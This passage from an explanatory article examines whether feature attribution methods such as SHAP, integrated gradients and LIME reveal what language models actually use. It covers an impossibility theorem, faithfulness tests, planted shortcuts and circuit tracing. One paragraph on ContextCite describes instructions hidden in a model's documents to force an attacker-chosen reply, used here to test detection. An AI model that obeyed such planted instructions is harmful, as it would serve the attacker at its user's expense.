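| 0.9 | $0.19a - 0.1$ | 0.5 and 0.53 | 1% |

Only the first baseline meets all the conditions. The last baseline is so close to the input that the score and the slope describe nearly the same part of the function. A nearby baseline makes the score a better guide to small changes, but the score then accounts for only a small difference in output.

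### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, proteins and shellfish) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks per dataset and explained each network's output on 20 test examples. To measure how the output actually changed near each example, they moved one feature at a time up and down by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the output at 20 points.

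The first task was to say whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, by comparing the signed score with a threshold. The second was to say whether the output varied unusually strongly with the feature, by comparing the absolute score with a threshold. Trying 40 thresholds showed the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance. The researchers suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be simple enough for the gradient at one input to describe how the network behaves at all nearby inputs. The image tests concerned single pixels, so they are a poor guide to words, since one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

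The rule for reading the scores probably made SHAP and IG look worse than necessary. For the linear model $f(x) = 2x$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of $-1$, raising $x$ raises the output, but the score is $-2$ because the input is below the baseline. In the tables, zero was each feature's average value, and SHAP also measures from an average. About half the values are below average, so the sign of the score would be no better than chance even for a linear model. Dividing the score by the input minus the baseline would recover the slope exactly. IG generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this explanation because no value is below the minimum. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every way of reading the scores.

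### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't say that trained models behave like its counterexamples. It says that a user who knows only that the model is a reasonably flexible network can't rule them out. Further knowledge about the model can help, and the example of $f$ and $h$ shows how much is needed. Suppose the slope changes by at most $\kappa$ for each unit that $x$ moves, and let $D$ be the distance from baseline to input. The score divided by $D$ is the average slope, so

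$$\left|\,\text{slope at the input} - \frac{\text{score}}{D}\,\right| \le \frac{\kappa D}{2}$$

For $h$, $\kappa$ is 4 and $D$ is 1, so a score of 1 is consistent with any slope from −1 to 3. The slope of $h$ is −1, the lowest value in this range. If we knew that $\kappa$ was below 2, a score of 1 would guarantee a positive slope. For a transformer with a zero baseline, a small $\kappa$ is unlikely, because normalization layers can make gradients very large near zero.

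In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for tabular data with a different method. They start with all the models that a user considers possible and that fit the prediction. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth is limited. The gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions, even when their slope is limited, but becomes informative when the slope also can't change too quickly.

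Their standard is strict in some cases. SHAP is also uninformative about sums of separate deep trees, one per feature. It correctly reports what each feature contributes to the prediction at one input, but the trees can output anything at other inputs. An "uninformative" score can therefore still accurately measure a feature's contribution to that prediction.

The result for gradients also weakens Bilodeau and colleagues' claim that the gradient always detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. This is true of any one differentiable model, but the claim requires a single size of change that works for all models, and in their proof the size can depend on the model. For any fixed size, some model is flat at the input and rises steeply right beside it. The gradient reliably shows whether small changes matter only if we know how quickly the gradient varies.

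### From numbers to words

Bilodeau and colleagues used no transformers in their experiments, and the theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously. It applies to small movements of an embedding, but users of language models usually want to know what would happen with a different word. According to the paper, the same proof would work for discrete inputs that can take more than a few values. A small example bears this out. Suppose two classifiers respond only to the last word of "The film was good":

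| Last word | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| mask | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 |
| great | 3 | −1 |

With a mask baseline, IG and SHAP give "good" a score of 2 in both models, which correctly predicts the effect of masking the word. The score does not predict the effect of changing "good" to "great", because completeness involves only the outputs for "good" and for the mask. Even the effect of masking a token matches its score only in special cases, such as additive models, because tokens may be redundant or needed jointly.

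For SHAP, the theorem covers only the marginal version, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a different proof to give similar results for the conditional one. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient and LIME. Technically, that excludes IG on mixture-of-experts models too, because switching between experts breaks completeness, but losing completeness doesn't make a score more reliable.

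### Replies to the theorem

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because a linear explanation shouldn't be expected to match a highly non-linear model. This is only partly right, since the theorem does need non-linear models, but they can be simple and only slightly non-linear, like the quadratic function $h$. The paper also criticizes the theorem for coming with no suggested alternative, but overlooks the option of querying the model directly. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, which can help when features interact but not with $f$ and $h$, which have only one feature.

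The argument that real models are smoother than the counterexamples defends SHAP only if there is a limit on how fast a model's slope changes, and that limit is tight enough for the distance to the baseline. Limiting how steep the model can be is not enough. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds under a limit on steepness. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds that known problems with SHAP scores also persist under such a limit, and even in models that are differentiable any number of times.

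Another response is to give up completeness, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers too restrictive. The paper keeps only linearity and builds a model's attribution from those for very simple functions. The theorem doesn't apply to a method of this kind, but that doesn't prove that the new scores predict the effect of a change.

### Interchangeable words

The theorem concerns what scores reveal about one model. A separate result from May 2026, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, concerns rankings across several models trained on the same data. It considers three properties:

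- A *faithful* ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
- A *stable* ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- A *complete* ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of IG and SHAP.

No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to each model's scores if, for some pair of features, one model scores the first higher and another model scores the second higher. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so the order disagrees with one model's scores. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. They also prove that strongly correlated features lead to such conflicts when training treats the features alike and always leaves some difference between their scores.

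For example, in the earlier models that compute $2a$ and $2b$, let $a$ and $b$ stand for "dull" and "tedious", and suppose the two words always occur together in the training reviews. Ranking "dull" first is faithful to the first model but wrong for the second. The difference matters even if we are explaining only one of the models, because deleting "tedious" changes only the second model's output. A ranking that holds for both models has to place the two words equally.

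Correlation makes a ranking unstable only when the features are also about equally important. The researchers trained 50 tree-based models on measurements of breast tumours and ranked features by their average absolute SHAP values. Two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, swapped in only 2 per cent. Conditional SHAP doesn't avoid the problem if two correlated features have equal effects and play the same causal role.

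The evidence on transformers is more limited. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT five times on a sentiment dataset, changing only the random seed, and ranked tokens by the attention they received. Whole rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 14.5 per cent of neighbouring token pairs had a flip rate above 10 per cent. "Not" and "bad" had a flip rate of 40 per cent. Training for three times as long did not change the overall share. These results are for attention scores, not SHAP values, and the paper presents them only as suggestive.

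The proposed remedy is to average SHAP scores over at least 25 separately trained models and to report ties where the order remains uncertain. For the two measures of tumour size, the flip rate fell from 45 per cent with single models to 30 per cent with averages over 25, and to zero with averages over 50. The zero was guaranteed, because the experiment had only 50 models and so only one possible average over 50. Training 25 copies of a large language model would also be very expensive. An average over many models describes what that kind of training tends to produce, so it can't show which of two words the model in use depends on.

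### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. They work out how many runs this takes for the watermark question, where the user wants to detect whether the output ever changes by at least $\varepsilon$ as a feature moves over a range of length $\delta$. They assume that the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement.

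With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, an output that has changed by 0.01 at some point can't return to its original value within 0.01 on either side of that point. The change is visible over a stretch of 0.02, which is 40 per cent of the range. Five random queries have a $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92 per cent, chance of detecting it. There are no false alarms, because if the model doesn't use the feature, changing the feature never changes the output.

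The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move at once. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance that one random query finds the change is $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000. The paper estimates that 90 per cent sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries. That figure is too low to guarantee this sensitivity, because it assumes that the visible stretch lies entirely inside the range. If the output changes only when all ten features are close to their upper limits, each stretch is half as long. The chance per query is then $0.2^{10}$, and the same sensitivity takes about 22 million queries.

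For text, the amount of computation needed depends on how narrow the question is. To check whether a model would still reject a loan application if the applicant had a different name, one can rerun the model with 50 other names. This takes less computation than IG with 100 steps, and it answers the question for those names without any theory of attribution. Searching for every word that matters takes much more computation. Trying 50 alternatives for each word of a 100-word prompt takes 5,000 runs, and trying them for every pair of words takes about 12 million.

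Random queries are also less reliable for text than for numbers. When there is a limit on how fast the output changes with a numeric input, one query also bounds the output at nearby values. Replacing a word is a discrete change without this guarantee, so even if fifty substitute names leave the output unchanged, the fifty-first may change it. The replacement can also garble the sentence, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that an intervention can itself be invalid. A direct query then still shows what the model does with the altered text, but it may reveal little about how the model uses the word in normal sentences.

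## How can anyone check whether an attribution is right?

Running a model on altered inputs shows how it responds to them, but judging a whole set of attribution scores is harder because there are usually no known correct scores to compare them with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to the model would not need to estimate their importance. The usual substitute is to remove the tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how far the output falls.

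### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and a good ranking makes the model's output fall early. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds the tokens back in the same order, and a good ranking makes the output rise early.

Suppose a classifier gives "a truly moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and a method ranks the tokens "moving", "truly", "film", "a". The table shows the probability as tokens disappear in this order and in the reverse order:

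| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored first | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Lowest-scored first | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The average approximates the area under the curve, and a lower area is better in a deletion test. Read from right to left, the second row is also the insertion curve for the method's ranking. Inserting "Moving" alone raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.85, and adding "truly" raises it to 0.92.

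Two other common measures look only at the top of the ranking. If $R$ is the set of top-scored tokens and $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the text without those tokens and $f(R)$ is the probability when only they remain. With $R$ containing just "moving", comprehensiveness is $0.95 - 0.60 = 0.35$ and sufficiency is $0.95 - 0.85 = 0.10$. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, average each measure over four sizes of $R$, from 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens.

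These numbers depend on the model as well as the ranking. If a review contains ten words and any one of them is enough for a positive prediction, removing the top two changes nothing, and comprehensiveness is zero even for a perfect ranking. The measures are therefore useful only for comparing rankings of the same texts on the same model. A random ranking is a weak baseline. Attribution methods beat it even on classifiers with random heads, and IG beat it on OLMoE although its scores had the wrong sum.

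### Texts with holes

Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in output could then come from either the lost information or the unfamiliar input. To separate these causes, they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, dropped from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the information was still there. More than four fifths of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input.

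Hase and colleagues agree that there is a problem but reject this account of it. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the fall. How the model would have behaved if it had seen such inputs in training is, in their view, a question about a different model. They object instead that the result depends on things nobody meant to measure.

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's importance is tested by replacing it with a mask. The model was never trained on a mask alone, so its output for one depends on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights. Suppose two such models both give "awful" a 0.9 probability of being negative, but one gives the mask 0.5 and the other gives it 0.8. Comprehensiveness is then 0.4 for the first model and 0.1 for the second, although both learned the same thing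 about "awful".

The method of removing tokens matters too. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and measured how well BERT and RoBERTa still classified the texts. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with mask tokens or blocked the model's attention to the removed positions. Setting embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy on film review sentences by up to 10 points more than masking did.

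They propose training the model on incomplete texts from the start, by adding to each batch a copy of every text with 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, it also lowered comprehensiveness from 52 to 36 points for LIME and from 17 to 12 for IG. The likely reason is that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a few tokens whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. This solution explains a specially trained model, so it doesn't help with a language model that someone else has already trained.

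The same experiments included a random search, which draws random sets of tokens, runs the test on each set and keeps the best one. With about 1,000 model runs, it beat IG in all 20 of the main comparisons and beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 out of 10. Random search has an advantage here because it chooses its answer by looking at the test result. But if these measures are treated as the definition of a correct attribution, a direct search for the best set of tokens would make IG unnecessary.

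### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues propose a different remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR). It deletes the top-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. On three photograph datasets, deleting the pixels that the gradient, IG or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than deleting random pixels, and usually less. This was partly because pixels with strongly negative scores ranked as unimportant. Squaring the scores before ranking put all three methods slightly ahead of random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared scores over noisy copies of the image, did much better.

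But ROAR measures whether a new network needs the information in the deleted pixels, which may not be the information the original network used. An artificial dataset in the paper shows the difference, though Hooker and colleagues use it to make a somewhat different point. Only four of its 16 features carry any signal about the label, so they created the worst possible ranking by putting the other 12 first. Deleting those features without retraining quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only the retrained test is reliable.

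But the original model did use the 12 features. All 16 features contain noise from the same source, and the model can use those without a signal to subtract that noise from the others. For example, let $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where the label depends only on $z$ and $\eta$ is noise. The best model computes $x_1 - x_2$. The feature $x_2$ contains no information about the label by itself, but without it the model can't remove the noise from $x_1$. The test without retraining therefore gave the right result for this model. The retrained model could do without the 12 features because it could cancel the noise by comparing the four informative ones with one another.

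*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR also has a persistent "blurriness bias", where blurrier maps tend to score better. ROAR is hard to apply to large language models because each ranking would require training several new models.

### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

In 2024, Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan introduced soft deletion, another attempt to avoid leaving abrupt gaps in the input. It keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's attribution score, scaled to between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. Soft sufficiency measures how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the original ones. Soft comprehensiveness instead zeroes each embedding with a probability equal to the scaled score, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change.

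Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this procedure. Take two methods that score four tokens as follows:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Tokens kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.60 |

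Both methods rank the tokens identically, but B keeps more of the text, so its output will usually stay closer to the original. Its better sufficiency has nothing to do with having found the right tokens. The effect was large for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
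| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing blanks out one token's representation at a time and measures the effect. Random scores came second out of eight methods, apparently because they kept the most words.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the tokens:

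$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

In the example, $\alpha = 2$ turns B's scores into A's, so the two methods get the same result. The test repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve. On the film reviews, random scores fell to last place for sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, while value zeroing rose from last place to first or second. Across five datasets, no method was clearly best for sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models.

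The corrected measures can still give a useless ranking a high score. On single sentences from film reviews, random scores ranked first for comprehensiveness on one model and second on the other. On one of the models, deleting part of a BoolQ text changed the output up to 2.4 times as much, on average, as setting the entire text to zero. This is hard to explain as a loss of information, since the blank text contains none. The correction makes the amount of deletion equal, but the model still processes inputs full of zero embeddings.

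### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can create an answer key by controlling what a model learns. Bastings and colleagues did this by adding invented tokens to three text classification datasets and making these tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- With a single token, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- With a token in context, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
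- With an ordered pair, both tokens are present and whichever comes first gives the label.

They copied texts from each dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels to match. Adding these copies to the original data made each dataset 20 per cent larger. They then trained a BERT model and an LSTM on each mixture. On new texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, all these models were at least 99.7 per cent accurate. Models trained on the original data alone were right half the time, as expected from guessing. The models trained on the mixtures must therefore have used the shortcut.

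The test is whether a method ranks the shortcut tokens at the top. Precision is the share of the top one or two tokens, depending on the shortcut, that belong to it. For sentences from film reviews, the results were:

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, $p = 2$ norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
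| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| IG, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm, the simplest method, did best on BERT. On the LSTM, it usually found only one of the two tokens, and the best method depended on the shortcut. IG with an unknown-word baseline was best for the token in context, and gradient times input was best for the ordered pair. A method that found the single token perfectly could still do poorly on another shortcut. Gradient times input had a precision of 1 for the single token on full-length reviews with the LSTM, but only 0.35 for the token in context.

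Taking the mean of the gradient's entries instead of their norm turned the best method for BERT into one of the worst. This casts doubt on some negative results elsewhere. Hase and colleagues left plain gradients out of their main table because this method did much worse than the others, but they had summed the entries, which ranks tokens in the same order as taking the mean.

On BERT, gradient times input and IG from a zero baseline had identical precision in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, probably because of layer normalization. BERT normalizes each embedding before its first layer, so the gradient at nearly every step of IG is a scaled-up copy of the gradient at the actual input. IG therefore ranks tokens in the same order as gradient times input.

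Planted shortcuts provide known correct answers, but only for very simple rules. An invented token that decides the label by itself may be easier to detect than an ordinary word with many uses. The correct answers also list only which tokens matter, so a method can get a perfect score on the ordered pair without showing that the order mattered.

### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

A developer who sees "#0" highlighted will notice that something is wrong, but real shortcuts can be less obvious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, detected knee arthritis or identified dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. A network counted as relying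 on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed more than 85 per cent of the predictions to that class, and as normal if it changed no more than 10 per cent.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, the attribution maps highlighted it, but they often did so for normal networks too. On the dog photographs, the similarity between the IG map and a map marking only the tag was 0.79 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the one that didn't. A user who already suspected that a network relied on the tag would have found apparent confirmation in both cases. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

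To test whether the maps reveal unknown shortcuts, the researchers compared the maps of normal and faulty networks on images without the tag. They conclude that the maps would not alert a user. Their figures don't fully support this, because the similarity for IG was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own scale. A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. If an image doesn't contain the tag, no map of that image can highlight it, so a developer would first have to come across images that do. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

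### Do attributions help people?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5 (definitely recommend). They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds, including SmoothGrad maps.

Without a warning, people gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Adding a warning did not lower the SmoothGrad rating. Only the group that had a warning and used TCAV rejected the classifier, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names in advance. Finding an unknown shortcut is mostly a matter of working out which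 concept to name, so TCAV does not solve that problem.

Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 user study by Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen, in which attribution maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did. Both studies used images, so they don't show how people would do with highlighted text, where each unit, unlike a pixel, already has a meaning.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

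Attribution has a better record on the narrower task of finding which passages led to a particular statement when a language model answers a question from documents in its prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this context attribution and distinguishes it from finding passages that support the statement. Suppose a document says that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1987, and the model writes that it opened in 1987. No passage supports this claim, but the one giving the two dates probably led to it.

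ContextCite works much like LIME. It repeatedly removes random sets of sentences from the documents, runs the model on the rest and records the probability of the original statement. It then fits an additive model to the log odds of these probabilities, with a penalty that pushes most sentences' scores to zero. This takes few runs because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. One example needed 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences.

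Anyone can check these scores by removing sentences and measuring how the probability of the statement changes. The researchers removed new random sets of sentences, added up the scores of those that remained, and measured the rank correlation between the sums and the actual probabilities. They also measured how much the statement's log-probability fell when they removed the top one, three or five sentences. On news summaries and two sets of questions, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat gradient norms, attention weights, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

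The tests favour ContextCite, since it fits almost exactly the quantity they measure. For this task, that is also its main strength. Its scores estimate the effect of removing sentences, and the tests check those estimates on sets of sentences that were not used to fit the model. The objection about texts with parts missing also has less force here, because a document without a few of its sentences is still readable. The scores are less accurate when sentences interact, for instance when two of them state the same fact, because the fitted model is additive.

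Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of planted-answer test on a model that generates text. They hid instructions in the documents that made the model give a response chosen by an attacker. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95 per cent of the time. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the top-ranked sentences instead of the full documents. Its answers also improved when it answered again from only those sentences. These experiments showed a benefit to a model rather than to a person.

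Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, extend LIME and SHAP to long documents with a framework called MExGen. It scores large units such as paragraphs first, then divides only the most important ones into sentences, phrases or words. If the model's probabilities aren't available, it can instead measure how similar the reply to each altered input is to the original reply. They report that MExGen's scores were more faithful than the rankings language models gave when asked which parts of the text mattered, even with a model as strong as DeepSeek-V3. Human raters saw differences in faithfulness between some versions that automated tests had scored about the same, but such ratings are better evidence of how convincing an explanation looks than of which parts of the text the model used.

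Methods of this kind also need much less access than methods that examine a model's internal activations. ContextCite needs only the probability of a given reply, and MExGen can work with only the reply's text. Saliency and IG, however, need the model's weights to compute gradients. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* makes the same point about SHAP's limited access needs, but warns that SHAP takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model and that probabilities aren't available for some closed models.

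*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid most of these calls. It trains a separate network on a model's prompts and replies to recognise which sentences belong together, then uses that network to train a second one that picks out the influential sentences in a prompt. After training, explaining a reply takes no further calls to the original model. However, the scores no longer come from changing the prompt being explained. A sentence may score highly because similar sentences often accompany such replies, even if deleting it would have left this reply unchanged.

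## Why can scores from input to output not reveal the internal steps?

An attribution can score every token correctly without showing how the model got from the tokens to the answer. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have stored a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Scores for the prompt's tokens can't show which it did.

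### Two networks with the same scores

Two toy networks show why. Both read the name of a city, with the rest of the prompt fixed, and return logits for Austin and Sacramento. The embeddings are $(1,0,0)$ for Dallas, $(0,1,0)$ for Houston and $(0,0,1)$ for Oakland. The two-step network multiplies the embedding $x$ by a matrix $A$ to get a vector with one entry for Texas and one for California. It then multiplies this vector by $B$ to get the logits. The direct network multiplies $x$ once, by $C$:

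$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad C = BA = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

For Dallas, the two-step network computes the state vector $(1,0)$ and then the logits $(4,0)$, while the direct network computes the logits directly from the input. Because $BAx = Cx$ for every vector $x$, the two networks produce the same logits even for embeddings that belong to no city. In both networks, the gradient of the Austin logit is $(4,4,0)$, and with a zero baseline, IG and the Shapley value each give Dallas a score of 4.

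Scores from input to output can't reveal the internal steps because of implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same function get the same scores. If two networks compute the same function through different steps, any rule for inferring the steps from the scores would give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. Explaining more prompts wouldn't help, because the scores match on every prompt.

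The steps do matter once someone changes the model. If Texas moved its capital, an engineer could correct the two-step network's answers for both Dallas and Houston by changing what $B$ does with Texas, but would have to correct each city separately in the direct network. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) make the same point about language models in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* If a model recalls compound facts whole, editing the simple facts behind them will never be enough to correct them.

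How far two networks have to agree depends on the method:

| Method | Scores are the same if the networks agree on |
|---|---|
| SHAP with token replacement | all token sequences, including those with filler tokens |
| Gradient | all embeddings close to the real input |
| Integrated gradients | all embeddings close to the path from baseline to input |

For the gradient and IG, the networks must also use the same embeddings. Two networks that agree on every possible text therefore get the same SHAP scores, but not necessarily the same IG scores. The earlier functions $f = a + b$ and $h = a + b + 6a(1-a)b$ agree on every text but get different IG scores. This difference does not show which steps a network uses to compute either function.

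Any network could be rewritten in countless ways that leave its function unchanged, and its scores fit all of these versions equally well. Choosing among them requires other information, such as what the model saw in training or what happens inside it. The argument therefore applies beyond toy examples, even though two separately trained language models practically never compute exactly the same function.

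### Routes that cancel

Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and AttnLRP are exceptions to this argument because they use the activity inside the network, so they can give different scores to networks with the same function. In the example, however, they give both networks the same scores. Relevance propagation assigns the Austin logit of 4 to the Texas entry and then passes all 4 back to Dallas. In the direct network, it passes the 4 straight to Dallas. Dallas scores 4 in both cases because a token's score measures how much relevance reaches it, regardless of the path.

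When credit arrives by several routes, these methods add it up. Consider a token with a one-number embedding $x$ that feeds two hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad f = 3h_1 - 3h_2$$

The table shows the output for $x = 1$ when someone cuts a route by setting its hidden unit to zero:

| Network | Output |
|---|---|
| Both routes intact | 0 |
| First route cut | −3 |
| Second route cut | 3 |

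By the chain rule, the gradient is the sum of the gradients along the two routes, $3 - 3 = 0$. IG and the Shapley value are also zero. These scores correctly describe the function, because the output is 0 for every $x$. But they don't show that the network uses the token, even though cutting either route changes the output by 3.

Relevance propagation loses the same information, but later in the calculation. If we add a second token with the value $y = 1$, then $f = 3h_1 - 3h_2 + y$ and the output is 1. The method's basic rule gives each term its contribution, which is 3 for $h_1$, −3 for $h_2$ and 1 for $y$. The last step then adds the contributions from $h_1$ and $h_2$, so $x$ receives $3 - 3 = 0$. A rule that gave negative contributions less weight would produce a score above zero, but that score would still combine both routes into one number.

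Partial cancellation is harder to notice, because a score of 2 can come from one route contributing 2, two routes contributing 1 each, or two routes contributing 5 and −3.

Skip connections in a transformer let a signal go either through each block or around it. A model with 32 layers and two blocks per layer has 64 blocks, which gives $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, routes from input to output, before counting the different positions that attention can carry the signal through. The gradient for a token is the sum over all these routes.

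### Finding Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

"Texas" isn't in the Dallas prompt, so there is no token to give its score to. A better rule for dividing credit could not fix this additional problem. A heatmap might highlight "Dallas", "state" and "capital", but one would expect the same highlights whether the model used two-step recall or retrieved a stored answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the step inside the model. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features. These features are artificial neurons that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and only a few are active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method on an 18-layer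 model.

For a given prompt, the researchers compute an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how strongly each feature drives others. The researchers remove the weak nodes and arrows, then group related features by hand. In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". The "Texas" features and features for "capital" together activated features that promote the output "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside this two-step route, and a single score for "Dallas" would add the effects of both routes together.

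The graph describes the replacement, so at first it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing groups of features in Claude itself:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | the features for naming a capital weaken, while "Texas" stays largely the same |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | the model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
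| Replace "Texas" with "California" | the model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento" even though its prompt still contained "Dallas".

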